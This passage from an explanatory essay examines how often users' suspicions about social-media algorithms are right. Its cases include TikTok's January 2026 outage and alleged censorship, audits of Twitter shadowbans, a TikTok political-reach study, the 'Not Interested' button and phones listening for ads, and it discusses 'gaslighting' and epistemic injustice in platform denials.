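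The feed can add to the repetition. A ranking system that predicts replies and viewing time can promote a complaint about the ranking system just as it would any other post. When the vlogger Tanya Burr tweeted that YouTube's algorithm had spoiled her video's chances, many worried fans and fellow creators replied, and Bishop points out that the tweet also reminded fans to watch the video. Li and colleagues believe that the volume of angry tweets helped push cases into Twitter's trending topics. A user who lingers on posts about shadowbans will probably see more of them, and may take their number as a sign of how common shadowbans are. None of these studies measured how much of the spread came from ranking and how much from people sharing posts with their followers.

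Some users go further and believe the feed has a message for them. *In FYP We Trust* (Cotter, DeCook and colleagues, 2022) named this "algorithmic conspirituality". It occurs when someone finds a personal, often revelatory meaning in a recommended post and attributes it to cosmic intervention through the algorithm. TikTok videos encourage this belief with phrases such as "If you're seeing this, it's meant for you". *Algorithmic conspirituality* (Kanthawala, Cotter and colleagues) identified five dimensions of the belief in such videos, including a conspiratorial one.

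People can understand how the technology works and still believe a video was meant for them. In *If you're reading this, it's meant for you*, Cotter, Ritchart and colleagues spoke to 25 TikTok users, who weighed technical and mystical explanations together and examined their own reactions to the videos. For *Whoever needs to see it, will see it*, De, Cotter and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 creators of such videos. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that telling viewers a video is meant for them makes it more persuasive.

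Such a message is almost impossible to disprove from inside the feed. Suppose a video tells viewers that someone they miss is about to call. People with nobody to miss scroll past, while people who do miss someone stay and comment, which leads the system to show the video to more people like them. Each new viewer then finds comments from strangers who all felt the video was meant for them. A post about suppression can attract believers in the same way.

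### Which groups correct themselves

None of these studies checked a group's theories against the real system over time, so only comparisons between cases suggest what helps. People testing Twitter's image cropping had the easiest conditions, because anyone could upload a picture and see the result at once. Many tests also appeared in shared threads, where others suggested that contrast, smiles, glasses or the order of the pictures might explain the crops. Conversations about cropping averaged 12.8 tweets, compared with fewer than 1.3 in the other three cases, but a few very long threads raised that average. In all four cases, the typical conversation was a single tweet with no replies.

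Apple Card users could not experiment in this way. A couple had to apply for credit, which might affect their credit ratings, and could not change one detail and try again. About a year and a half later, the regulator found no unlawful discrimination, but people continued to post unequal credit limits as signs of bias. Their doubts may have been reasonable, since a writer for TechCrunch argued that the regulator's methods fell well short of a modern audit. But more anecdotes of the same kind could not settle whether the limits were biased.

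Fan organisers have a strong incentive to be right, because a bad tutorial wastes thousands of people's time or gets their comments pushed down. They distrust other clubs' tutorials and retest them. But a few leaders work out how the algorithm behaves, and ordinary members get instructions without the full reasoning. When members ask whether their efforts make any difference, organisers cite other idols' successes or tell them that the idol has nobody else, which fans call "guilt-tripping". Some clubs also consider members' participation when they hand out priority access to concert tickets. In those clubs, it is easier to blame a failed campaign on lazy fans than on a wrong theory.

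Open disagreement alone is not enough to settle a suspicion. Sceptics on the shadowban forums could speak freely, but no one had a figure for normal reach, so no result could show that either side was wrong. Li and colleagues suggest tools that would gather rival hypotheses in one place, with the evidence for and against each. These would help where the evidence exists but is scattered across hundreds of threads.

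## How often are the suspicions right?

In the best-documented checks, users were often right that something had happened but less often right about why. A creator who says that TikTok buried her video because its owners dislike her politics is making three claims: her video lost viewers (an effect), the platform demoted it (a cause), and someone wanted it demoted (a motive). An outsider can confirm the effect and still find that she is wrong about the cause or the motive.

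### TikTok in January 2026

On 22 January 2026, TikTok announced that a group of mostly American investors had taken control of its US business. The lead investors included Oracle, the technology firm run by Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump. Within days, some users found that their videos would not upload or showed zero views. Many of these videos were about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or the fatal shootings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis.

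CNN reported that the comedian Meg Stalter tried several times to upload a video about ICE, then deleted her account because she believed TikTok was censoring the subject. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, said, "TikTok is now state-controlled media" (Reason, 2026). The suspicion was reasonable given what users could see. TikTok had just changed owners, one of the new owners had known political ties, and political videos were failing.

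TikTok blamed a power outage at a partner's data centre for the failed uploads and the false zeros, according to the Associated Press's *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026). Some people were not convinced, and between 22 and 26 January users deleted the app at more than twice the average rate of the previous 30 days, although the number of daily users still rose by 2 per cent.

An outage should affect posts on every subject, while political censorship should not affect posts about recipes. Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven other academics checked this in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* They tracked public posts from 1 to 29 January that contained political keywords ("ice", "alex pretti", "renee good", "trump" and "epstein") or non-political ones ("recipe" and "oscar").

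Posts on all of these topics dropped to almost zero on 25 January, the day of the reported outage. Posts about ICE and the two shootings recovered about 24 hours later. Total views of both political and non-political topics also collapsed, then began to rise again. TikTok's account is more believable because a winter storm was cutting power across parts of the eastern and southern United States at the time, and other technology companies had server failures.

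This is good evidence against a broad block on political subjects, but it would not reveal a selective one. A search for "ice" returns videos from the agency's supporters as well as its critics. If TikTok had removed one in 50 videos critical of ICE (an invented figure), the total for "ice" would have fallen by less than 2 per cent, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily variation. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed a small number of removals or shadowbans. They also could not directly test the complaint that For You feeds contained less politics, because they had no access to individual feeds.

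TikTok said it had not changed its algorithm since the takeover. Guinaudeau told NPR that outsiders had no way to verify this, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

Such totals miss cases like a later one that the journalist Hunter Walker describes in Talking Points Memo's *TikTok Doesn’t Want Us To Talk About the News* (June 2026). Walker posted a video about Mussolini's great-grandson, a footballer with fans on the far right. TikTok removed it for promoting hateful organisations and rejected his appeal, but restored it after he wrote to the company's press office. Walker was right about the removal, and the reversal suggests that it was a mistake. But he had only begun posting regularly the month before, so he could not compare the new owners' moderation with the old owners'.

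### The blocked word "Epstein"

Guinaudeau's team could not study another complaint from the same week because it concerned private messages. Users reported that TikTok would not let them send the word "Epstein", after months of news about the late sex offender's connection to Trump. They saw a warning that the message might break the platform's rules. According to one widely shared post, reproduced by the Daily Dot, users in Britain could send the word.

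*TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (Allyn, 2026) reports that in NPR's tests, some people could send the word "Epstein" and others could not. TikTok said it had no rule against the name and was still looking for the cause.

Richard Lawler of The Verge ran a control test and found that TikTok was blocking many one-word messages, including "test", according to The Express Tribune's *Is TikTok DM blocking word Epstein in US?* (2026). Full sentences containing "Epstein" went through. A ban on the name would have blocked those sentences and let "test" through, so users were almost certainly wrong about the cause. A fault in an American data centre would also explain why British users were unaffected, which had seemed to point to American censorship. Lawler's test does not explain why a technical fault triggered a warning about the rules.

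Officials made the same mistake as users. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, announced a review of whether TikTok was breaking state law by censoring criticism of Trump. His office said it had "independently confirmed instances" of suppression but did not elaborate, according to The Standard's *Californias Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing content critical of Trump*. Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts* reports that in one check his staff described, they sent a message containing "Epstein" and got the warning. This confirmed that the warning appeared, but they would have needed to send "test" as well to get some evidence about the cause.

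Newsom asked the state's Department of Justice to decide whether TikTok had broken the law. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California announced investigation into TikTok over alleged censorship* (2026) listed the matter as "under deliberation" in late January. California does not appear to have published a finding since.

### Shadowbans that leave a trace

Some kinds of shadowban are easier to verify than a fall in views, because anyone can look for the missing account. In Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, the researchers used software to check more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles in April 2020 for three restrictions:

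- a suggestion ban, in which Twitter never suggests the account to people who are searching
- a search ban, in which the account is missing from results even for its exact name
- a ghost ban, in which a notice that the tweet is unavailable replaces the user's tweet

They checked four sets of accounts and the people those accounts had interacted with. On average, Twitter was restricting 2.34 per cent of users in the networks around randomly chosen accounts, 1.97 per cent around known bots, 0.74 per cent around celebrities and 0.50 per cent around members of the French parliament. These are minimum figures, since Twitter may also have reduced visibility in ways the software could not detect.

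In 2018 Twitter said that it did not shadowban and attributed some missing accounts to bugs. If a bug struck users at random, the affected accounts would be spread evenly, but Le Merrer and colleagues found them in clusters. In the networks around randomly chosen accounts, about 17 per cent of a restricted user's contacts were also restricted, compared with 2 per cent of other users' contacts. The researchers conclude that a random bug is statistically unlikely, but a bug need not be random. A faulty spam filter, for example, might catch a group of people who share one another's posts. The clusters weaken Twitter's explanation but don't show that anyone at the company chose these users.

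Conservatives were among those who complained most loudly. In 2018 Twitter's search box stopped suggesting the names of several prominent Republicans. According to Tech Policy Press, Twitter later said the fault had affected hundreds of thousands of accounts across the political spectrum. If that is true, the Republicans were right that their names had disappeared from the suggestions but wrong that Twitter had singled them out.

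Two studies by the same team looked for such a bias. *Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023) repeatedly tested about 25,000 American accounts in 2020 and 2021, and found that shadowbans were fairly rare and fell more often on accounts that behaved like bots. The team's earlier paper, *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (2021), found little sign that right-wing accounts were more likely to be affected, after allowing for incivility, bot-like behaviour and network size.

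In the Center for Democracy and Technology's 2022 survey, nearly one in ten American social media users believed that a platform had shadowbanned them. The low rates above don't show that most of these people were mistaken. The survey covered every platform and any time in a person's life, while Le Merrer's team took one snapshot of one platform. Respondents could also have had in mind a lower rank in a feed, which none of the three checks would reveal. Nobody tested the respondents' accounts after the survey.

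### Did TikTok favour one political side?

Most views on TikTok come from the For You feed, so a lower rank there is the form of shadowban that matters most on the platform. In the Center's survey, 44 per cent of those who believed a platform had shadowbanned them based that belief on a drop in likes, views or similar figures, and 42 per cent had checked from a second account. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) shows how comparing views can mislead professional researchers as well as users.

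In April 2026, three months after the takeover, the researchers recorded the public counters on 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour. The accounts took opposing sides on Trump, Israel and Palestine, or immigration enforcement. The researchers measured reach as views per thousand followers. When they treated every hourly reading as a separate observation, the two sides differed by more than chance would produce once in 10¹⁴⁰ tries.

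But the readings were not independent. A video with a high view count at noon still has a high one at one o'clock, so the second reading adds almost no information. The 173,050 hourly readings of relevant videos held about as much information as 960 independent videos would, and the videos they covered came from only a few dozen accounts. To show how misleading this is, the researchers shuffled the political labels among the accounts at random, which removed any real effect of politics. The hourly analysis still found a significant gap 95 per cent of the time. An analysis that counted each account once found one about 4 per cent of the time, which is roughly the error rate such a test should have.

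For the comparison between accounts they used a measure called Cliff's δ:

δ = chance that a random account from side A has more reach than one from side B − chance of the reverse

δ is 0 when neither side has an advantage and 1 when every account on side A scores higher than every account on side B. With one value per account, δ was 0.08 for Trump and 0.06 for Israel and Palestine, and neither differed reliably from zero. Much of the original gap probably came from differences between the accounts. Pro-Palestinian accounts typically had 3.6 times as many followers as pro-Israeli ones. Views rise more slowly than followers, so dividing views by followers makes a large account look suppressed.

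This is weaker evidence of fair treatment than it may seem. For the Trump accounts, the data are compatible with a δ as high as 0.49, which would mean that a pro-Trump account had more reach than an anti-Trump one about three times in four. Ibrahim and Girmay report no evidence of "moderate-to-large" suppression, but they could have missed a moderate amount. They also had only 11 accounts that posted about immigration enforcement, too few to test the complaint users made in January.

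The study did find that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos drew more likes, shares and saves per view. The researchers suggest that a more engaged audience better explains what people take for a shadowban. Creators with enthusiastic viewers may well expect more viewers, but the study did not ask creators what they believed or why.

Researchers can settle more when they have access to a platform's own experiments. Ibrahim and Girmay cite a study by Huszár and colleagues, which used a randomly chosen group of Twitter users whose timelines the company had not ranked by algorithm. Huszár and colleagues estimated that the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries they studied. So political differences in reach do exist, but in this case the difference was the opposite of what many conservatives suspect.

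### The "Not Interested" button

TikTok users also complain that the feed keeps showing them things they have rejected. Kaplan and colleagues ran their study because of such reports, one of them told Ars Technica (*TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs*, 2026). Users can tell TikTok to show less of something by pressing "Not Interested", which appears in the share menu or after a long press on the video.

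The researchers ran the TikTok app on simulated Android phones, using software to swipe and press buttons. Their main innovation was to copy an account's history by recording the data it sent to TikTok as it watched videos, then sending the same data from new accounts. In a check, the copies' feeds contained about as many cooking videos as the original's. The researchers therefore had several accounts with the same history that could then behave differently, which an ordinary user never has.

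At the start of each run, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results and then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. TikTok adapted quickly. Cooking made up 44.5 per cent of one account's feed, against 8.5 per cent for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5 and 1.5 per cent.

The researchers then tested ways to undo this, starting with cooking. They assigned two copies to each kind of behaviour and ran each copy through another 200 videos.

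| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of its feed that was about cooking |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The button therefore worked, even though the accounts had watched each video before rejecting it. It reduced cooking videos to about the level seen by an account with no history. In 15 further runs, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five.

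In the last phase, some accounts started watching videos on the topic again, while matching accounts kept rejecting them. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse when the accounts that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than the matching accounts.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
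| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

These results support part of the complaint. Unwanted videos can return after a user has rejected dozens of them, and using the button did not prevent this in a third of the runs. But Ars Technica's summary, that the old content comes back unless the user keeps giving the same feedback, overstates the finding. Every account that relapsed had gone back to watching the topic. None had stopped pressing the button and skipped the videos instead, so the study doesn't show what happens when a user rejects a topic and then just skips it.

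Whether a relapse is a fault depends on the user. Someone who takes up cooking again may be glad to see recipes, but someone trying to stop gambling may watch one betting video in a weak moment and get many more, even though she had told the app plainly what she wanted.

A user can also be right that cooking videos keep appearing in her feed and still be wrong that the button does nothing. At 4.75 per cent, she would still see nine or ten cooking videos in every 200 and might well conclude that TikTok had ignored her. Kaplan and colleagues similarly note that a real change can fall short of what users expect. Their software was also more persistent than most people, and each of its accounts had only one interest and never liked, shared or commented on anything.

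### Phones that seem to listen

Many people believe that their phones listen to conversations to choose advertisements. Their usual evidence is an advertisement for something they talked about but never searched for.

In a 2018 study called *Panoptispy*, Elleen Pan and colleagues checked 17,260 Android apps for secret recording. They examined the apps' code for ways to use the microphone and camera, ran many of the apps with software that pressed buttons automatically, and inspected what the apps sent over the internet. They found no app that secretly recorded sound and sent it away. But some apps, including the one for the delivery service GoPuff, sent pictures or video of the user's screen to other companies without making this clear.

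The study could have missed an app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only a few words. Its automated tests also included no conversations. In 2019 the security company Wandera ran a test closer to what users do. It played pet-food advertisements to an iPhone and a Samsung phone for half an hour on each of three days and kept two identical phones in a silent room. No pet-food advertisements appeared on the exposed phones and their data use did not jump, but the test covered only one subject on two phones over three days.

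Some marketing has encouraged the belief that companies use people's conversations to target advertisements. In 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that Cox Media Group, an American media company, was promoting a service called "Active Listening" that it said did this. The sales material is evidence that the company claimed this ability, but not that it had a working system.

Chance can produce many of the matches people notice between their conversations and the advertisements they see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman sees 50 advertisements a day and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching something she talked about that day. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent, so she will see one on about 18 days a year. She will remember those matches and forget the thousands of advertisements that matched nothing. Advertisers can also target her using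 her location, her browsing and her similarity to other customers, so many advertisements will match her conversations because both reflect her interests. The matches people notice are usually real, but they are poor evidence that a microphone recorded the conversation.

### Why nobody can give an accuracy rate

Counting these verdicts would not show how often users are right, because the cases are not a random sample of suspicions. Researchers and journalists choose claims that are prominent, important or easy to test. Most suspicions concern one person's account, and no outsider looks at them.

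That selection can badly distort the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users have 1,000 suspicions. Of these, 200 are about political censorship, and 20 of them are correct. The other 800 are about faulty buttons and counters, and 400 of them are correct. Overall, 42 per cent of the suspicions are correct. If researchers check 50 of the political suspicions and only 10 of the others, they can expect to confirm about five of each, or 17 per cent of the 60 they checked. A different choice of cases could make users look more accurate than they are.

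It is also unclear what to count. Thousands of people shared the theory that TikTok was censoring videos about ICE, which could count as one false alarm or thousands. Whether users were right about "Epstein" depends on whether they suspected that TikTok blocked the message or that it had banned the name. In the Twitter cropping case, users were right about the direction of the bias, but their most famous examples greatly exaggerated its size. A rate based on suspicions would also leave out anything users never suspect, such as TikTok withholding a safety feature from some of them.

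A fair estimate would need a random sample of users who recorded their suspicions as they arose, including the vague and trivial ones. Somebody would then have to check each suspicion against the platform's logs, judging separately whether the suspected effect occurred and whether the user was right about its cause. Outsiders seldom get to see those logs.

| Suspicion | Test | Verdict | What the test could not see |
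|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok suppressed posts about ICE in January 2026 | Compared political and non-political keywords over time | Effect real, but an outage is the likelier cause | Rare removals, bias within a topic, individual feeds |
| TikTok banned "Epstein" in messages | Sent other single words and whole sentences | Effect real for some users, cause almost certainly wrong | The exact fault |
| Twitter secretly hid accounts | Checked search, suggestions and threads | Real for a small share of users, motive unknown | Lower ranking in feeds |
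| TikTok gave one political side less reach in April 2026 | Compared the reach of opposing accounts | No reliable difference | Small and moderate effects, immigration enforcement |
| TikTok's "Not Interested" button does not work | Gave accounts with identical histories different behaviour | It works, but the topic can return if the user watches it again | Real users, and those who stop pressing but do not resume watching |
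| Phones listen in order to target advertisements | Inspected apps' code and data, played sounds to phones | No evidence of secret audio recording | Speech turned into text on the phone |

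## Why are suspicions dismissed, and does dismissal silence people?

In 2018 Instagram told the news site TechCrunch that shadowbanning was "not a real thing", and its head, Adam Mosseri, later repeated the denial to his followers. Many people who earned money on the app disagreed, because their posts had stopped appearing under the hashtags they used. Cotter (2023) studied the dispute in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, using forum posts, blogs, videos and interviews with 17 influencers. The idea of black box gaslighting was developed from this study.

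### How a denial can produce self-doubt

Cotter first points to Instagram's authority. Influencers know that the company has information about its algorithms that they will never see, so many of them check rumours against its statements. An influencer called Lacey worked at a marketing company whose staff guessed that reach had fallen because Instagram was penalising people for using the same hashtags on every photo. After Instagram's denial, Lacey decided that shadowbanning probably wasn't real.

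The company's authority is real but partial. It knows more about what its algorithm can do, but creators may know more about what happens to a particular account, because they watch their own figures every day and even engineers cannot always explain what a trained model does with one post.

Instagram's denials were about how the system was designed, while influencers were complaining about its results. Mosseri said nobody was guaranteed a place in Explore, the app's page of recommended posts, and added, "Sometimes you get lucky, sometimes you won't." That was true, but Instagram could still have been ranking people lower for behaving like bots. Instagram also hid recent posts under some hashtags, including #snowstorm and #sunbathing, after users reported content there. Anyone who used one of those hashtags could lose viewers without knowing why.

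Once the company has denied shadowbanning, a person who still claims to have been shadowbanned risks looking irrational or ill-informed. The risk is greatest for influencers who sell advice, since their income depends on their credibility. Cotter concludes that people who want to hold a platform to account must first establish that their criticism is legitimate, and that the platform has the advantage in that dispute.

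On this account, a company gaslights users when it contradicts what they experienced without helping them understand it, even if the users are wrong and the company doesn't intend to confuse them. A truthful one-line denial could therefore count, although "gaslighting" usually means deliberate abuse. TikTok's response to the complaints of January 2026 fits the definition poorly, since the company offered an explanation that outsiders could partly check.

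The interviews show that the denial persuaded some influencers and angered others, but not how many changed their minds, because nobody measured their opinions before and after it.

### Two meanings of "shadowban"

Companies and users often mean different things by "shadowban". Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy and Technology writes in Tech Policy Press that Reddit and Twitter have both defined it as making posts invisible to everyone except their author. Platforms say they rarely or never do this, and Nicholas thinks they are probably telling the truth. But users the Center interviewed also used the word for being missing from a hashtag or search suggestions, or being ranked lower in a feed.

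Several platforms admit to that kind of reduction. Gillespie traces the policy at Facebook and Instagram to a May 2018 announcement that they would limit the spread of posts that were misleading or harmful but did not break their rules. Instagram's denial came the same year. YouTube followed in January 2019 with a post titled "Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube", which presented the policy as part of its work on quality. In July 2021 Instagram gave users a setting for sensitive content. The default was "limit", so users learned that Instagram was already reducing such content unless they chose otherwise.

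Gillespie shares Cotter's worry that the word "shadowbanning" may help platforms dodge the criticism behind it, and prefers the term "reduction". If a user asks whether Instagram has shadowbanned her, the company can say no under its own definition. It would be harder for the company to avoid a question about whether it has excluded her posts from recommendations because of their content.

Platforms have also explained reported shadowbans as technical glitches, dull content or chance, according to Inforrm (2022). These explanations are hard to challenge because any of them could be true of a given post and only the company has the records.

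### Does it matter who is complaining?

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice about who the speaker is. A police officer who disbelieves a witness because the witness is Black commits this injustice, but a doctor who rejects a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis on good medical grounds does not.

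For *What are you doing, TikTok?* (2024), Daniel Delmonaco, Samuel Mayworm, Oliver Haimson and others, mostly at the University of Michigan, surveyed and interviewed social media users of different races, genders and sexual orientations. Many who believed that platforms had shadowbanned them were frustrated and thought worse of the platforms. Some had tested one another's suspicions and shared the results, a practice the researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation". Mayworm wants platforms to explain why they suppress certain kinds of content, and to validate users' experiences instead of denying the suppression.

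The companies' behaviour fits Fricker's concept only loosely, because they issued general statements, so a Black transgender creator and a white male one read the same denial. Some of the disbelief is also reasonable. Ibrahim and Girmay cite the Michigan study as an example of users treating a gap in views between similar posts as definitive proof, but such a gap can have other causes. A platform can accept that a creator lost viewers without accepting her explanation, and this seems the most useful way to "validate" her experience.

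The same denial can still harm some groups more than others. The Michigan team notes that its findings agree with earlier research in which moderation fell disproportionately on marginalised users, particularly Black and transgender people. If so, these users have more to lose when a company refuses to discuss demotion. That is unfair because of the moderation and its effects, not because the company believes some users less than others.

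Divon, Are and Briggs (2025) make a broader case against Meta and TikTok in *Platform gaslighting*, based on 36 sets of interview data and six public statements by platforms. Their participants were Jewish creators fighting antisemitism, Palestinian creators campaigning for human rights and sex-positive creators. People in all three groups described platforms contradicting or belittling their experiences. The paper calls this epistemic injustice, a wider term for wronging people as sources of knowledge. But because the groups are so different, the shared pattern could also mean that these companies dismiss nearly everyone. To test this, researchers would need to send a platform identical complaints from people with different apparent identities and compare the replies.

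Prejudice may have more influence among creators. An influencer of colour who suspects racial bias can meet resistance from successful white influencers who have never had her problem. They have more followers and standing than she does, but no secret data. Their resistance is closer to testimonial injustice than a corporate press statement is, although the evidence for it is qualitative and does not measure differences in who is believed.

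Ajmani, Foriest and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Knowledge is Valued?*, apply epistemic injustice to methods of knowing as well as to people. This wider concept better describes what the companies do, because they discount screenshots, second accounts and pooled anecdotes no matter who presents them, while keeping to themselves the data that could show whether those methods had found something. Fricker describes a related injustice, in which people lack the shared concepts to make sense of what happens to them. Users filled such a gap when they adopted the word "shadowban", and a company that insists on a narrower meaning leaves them with fewer ways to describe their experience.

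### Experts, friends and self-doubt

Companies have an interest in rejecting accusations, and some of their replies shift attention to the user's abilities. *Making sense of glitches* observes that when platforms blame glitches and deny shadowbanning, they seem to question how well users understand the technology. In a 2017 post, Instagram attributed complaints about lost hashtag reach to a fault that it said it lacked the resources to fix. Most of the post was advice on making good content, which some influencers took as blaming them.

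Experts who reject a suspicion usually object to the evidence. In an analysis for Good Authority, Guinaudeau and colleagues found that an outage was the more likely cause of TikTok's January problems. They warn that people can find examples of many things on such a popular platform on any given day. A few suspicious videos therefore do not establish a pattern. They also say that the data TikTok releases are not good enough for a closer analysis, and they want platforms to give outsiders a way to study their recommender systems. Their caution is lost if a reporter or a company shortens "we found no evidence of widespread suppression" to "there was no suppression".

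Friends and other users can be too dismissive or too ready to believe. A person who says an app is working against her may sound paranoid, particularly if the company has just denied it. But The Brock Press' *The race to label a glitchy TikTok as “censorship” signals eroding trust* describes the opposite reaction to a video that glitched after the speaker said "Syria". Some commenters only noted the timing, others declared "this is censorship", and some explained how to re-record the message so it would be harder to alter. In a thread like that, others may instead dismiss the commenter who suggests an ordinary fault.

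Users also dismiss their own suspicions. When an influencer named Emily was asked whether Instagram had shadowbanned her, she answered, "I'm not sure." Her engagement had suddenly collapsed, so she used a second account to look for her posts under their hashtags. She sometimes found them but often did not. Some participants in the *Siren Song* interviews were similarly unsure whether a chatbot's odd answer was manipulative. Such doubt is reasonable when the evidence is mixed. It becomes a problem if everyone with a mixed result says nothing, because then nobody can pool the results.

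### What is the evidence for silencing?

To test directly whether dismissal silences people, researchers could put a harmless fault into an app and wait for users to report it. They would answer half of the reports with a flat denial and the other half with a promise to investigate, then introduce a second fault and count how many users in each group reported it. Research on shadowbanning has not used this design. Most of it consists of interviews and surveys about how people feel, and it offers little evidence on whether ridicule or a fear of seeming paranoid stops them from reporting.

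The interview studies describe in detail how uncertainty harms creators, but their samples are small. Duffy and Meisner interviewed 30 creators who had marginalised identities or worked in stigmatised genres for *Platform governance at the margins*. Kojah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used diaries and interviews with eight creators to study the work of coping with shadowbanning. People who keep quiet because they were mocked are less likely to volunteer for such studies, so interviews may miss the people who would best support the claim that dismissal silences users.

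Surveys cover more people but do not ask whether dismissal silences them. In a US survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), people who believed they had been shadowbanned often felt persecuted by the companies and gaslit by their denials. Nicholas adds that the belief left some interviewees isolated and deeply distrustful of moderation, but this does not show whether they complained less afterwards.

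*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) surveyed 627 TikTok users in Britain. Marginalised users often felt that TikTok censored posts that broke no rules. The questionnaire listed very low view counts as a possible sign of suppression, and according to the paper, the word "censorship" may have influenced the answers. The answers measure what people believed had happened to them, not whether they dared to say so.

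Research on self-censorship comes closer to showing whether dismissal silences people, although it concerns opinions and not complaints about software. The "spiral of silence" is the theory that people who think they hold a minority view keep quiet, which makes the view seem even rarer and discourages others who share it from speaking. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) asked Reddit users what they would do with a view they would not share from their main account. The most common answer, from 68 people, was to read the discussion without joining it, and 34 would talk to friends and family offline. If people with doubts about an algorithm behave the same way, many suspicions will survive in private conversations that companies and researchers cannot count.

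*Silence and Noise* (2026), a study of self-censorship among American social media users, points out that a decision not to post leaves nothing to observe. Researchers therefore depend on what people say about themselves. Platforms have the same problem with complaints, because they can count the messages that arrive but not the ones that people started and deleted.

The largest related experiments tested secrecy rather than dismissal. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Filtering changed what people could see but not how they behaved. The paper also describes an earlier study of Facebook by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. When Facebook removed a comment and told the person who wrote it, that person became less likely to post similar comments. When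 Facebook only filtered the comment from view, it had no significant effect on the person's later comments.

A plausible explanation is that many authors did not notice the filtering. If so, secrecy may prevent more complaints than ridicule does. The Facebook result cannot prove this, because removal and notice happened together and either could have changed the authors' behaviour.

In some cases, denial also made people speak out more. After Instagram said it did not shadowban, a member of a Facebook group asked why, then, her posts had been missing from hashtags for three or four months. The denial persuaded Lacey, but other influencers concluded that the company was lying and began to rely more on one another for information.

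The group Hacking//Hustling ran its own survey, with results published by Salty. About 31 per cent of sex workers said that a platform had shadowbanned them, compared with 13 per cent of activists, organisers and protesters. Among people in both groups, the figure was 51 per cent. These figures are self-reported, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but those who reported a shadowban had not accepted the platforms' denials.

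Politicians have complained even more loudly, and according to Nicholas, some have used alleged shadowbanning to justify laws restricting moderation, including in Texas and Florida. Dismissal may therefore affect some people more than others. A user with few followers and ambiguous evidence has little to gain by persisting, while a politician or an organised community can turn a denial into publicity. This is consistent with the interviews, but nobody has measured it. If so, public complaints will over-represent people who already have an audience.

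### When false accusations help the guilty

Companies and experts have good reasons not to accept every accusation. Many suspicions are wrong about the cause, and believing them has drawbacks. Guinaudeau and colleagues describe one such drawback in Good Authority as the "Suspect's Dividend". If people will accuse a company of favouring the government whether or not it does so, the company may as well favour the government and collect the benefits. The researchers present this as the inverse of the "Liar's Dividend", the advantage liars gain when fakes are common enough for them to dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

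The argument depends on the difference between how the public treats innocent and guilty companies, which can be written as:

Extra cost of misbehaving = (share who believe the accusation when it is true − share who believe it when it is false) × cost if everyone believed it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform would lose $100 million if everyone believed it censored critics of the government, and that the government's favour is worth $30 million to it.

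| How the public treats accusations | Believe it if true | Believe it if false | Extra cost of censoring | Does censoring pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 70% | 10% | $60 million | No |
| Believes nearly all of them | 90% | 80% | $10 million | Yes |
| Dismisses nearly all of them | 10% | 5% | $5 million | Yes |

The second row is the Suspect's Dividend, which Guinaudeau and colleagues offer as a possibility without showing that any company has reasoned this way. In the third row, the public dismisses every suspicion, which gives a company just as little reason to behave well. The public can deter misconduct only if it can tell true accusations from false ones, and that requires somebody to check them.

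Even false accusations can lead people to check, as the complaints about TikTok did. But a user who writes "my ICE videos have had no views since Sunday, has anyone's cooking video gone through?" invites a check more directly than one who writes that TikTok has become state media.

Platforms also have a reasonable argument for secrecy. Nicholas gives the example of a troll who tries every misspelling of a sexist slur to find one that the filter misses. If the platform told him about each demotion, he would know which spellings to abandon. Nicholas would therefore let platforms hide individual shadowbans from people who are trying to get round moderation, but would have them admit to the practice, publish the circumstances in which they use it and share data with vetted researchers.

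### A legal right to an explanation

The European Union's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), sometimes requires platforms to explain why they made a user's content less visible. Article 17 requires a statement of reasons for "any restrictions of the visibility" of that content, as quoted by Techdirt. This applies when a platform restricts content because it considers it illegal or contrary to its terms. Platforms don't have to explain why a video does badly if the cause is a ranking model predicting few likes, so many creators who lose viewers would still receive no explanation.

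As far as Leerssen (2024) could tell in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, was the first to test the duty in a shadowbanning case. Mekić had written a newspaper article arguing that a proposed European law against child abuse would enable mass surveillance, and posted about it on X. Soon afterwards, according to Leiden University (2025), other users told him they could not find him, and he might never have known otherwise.

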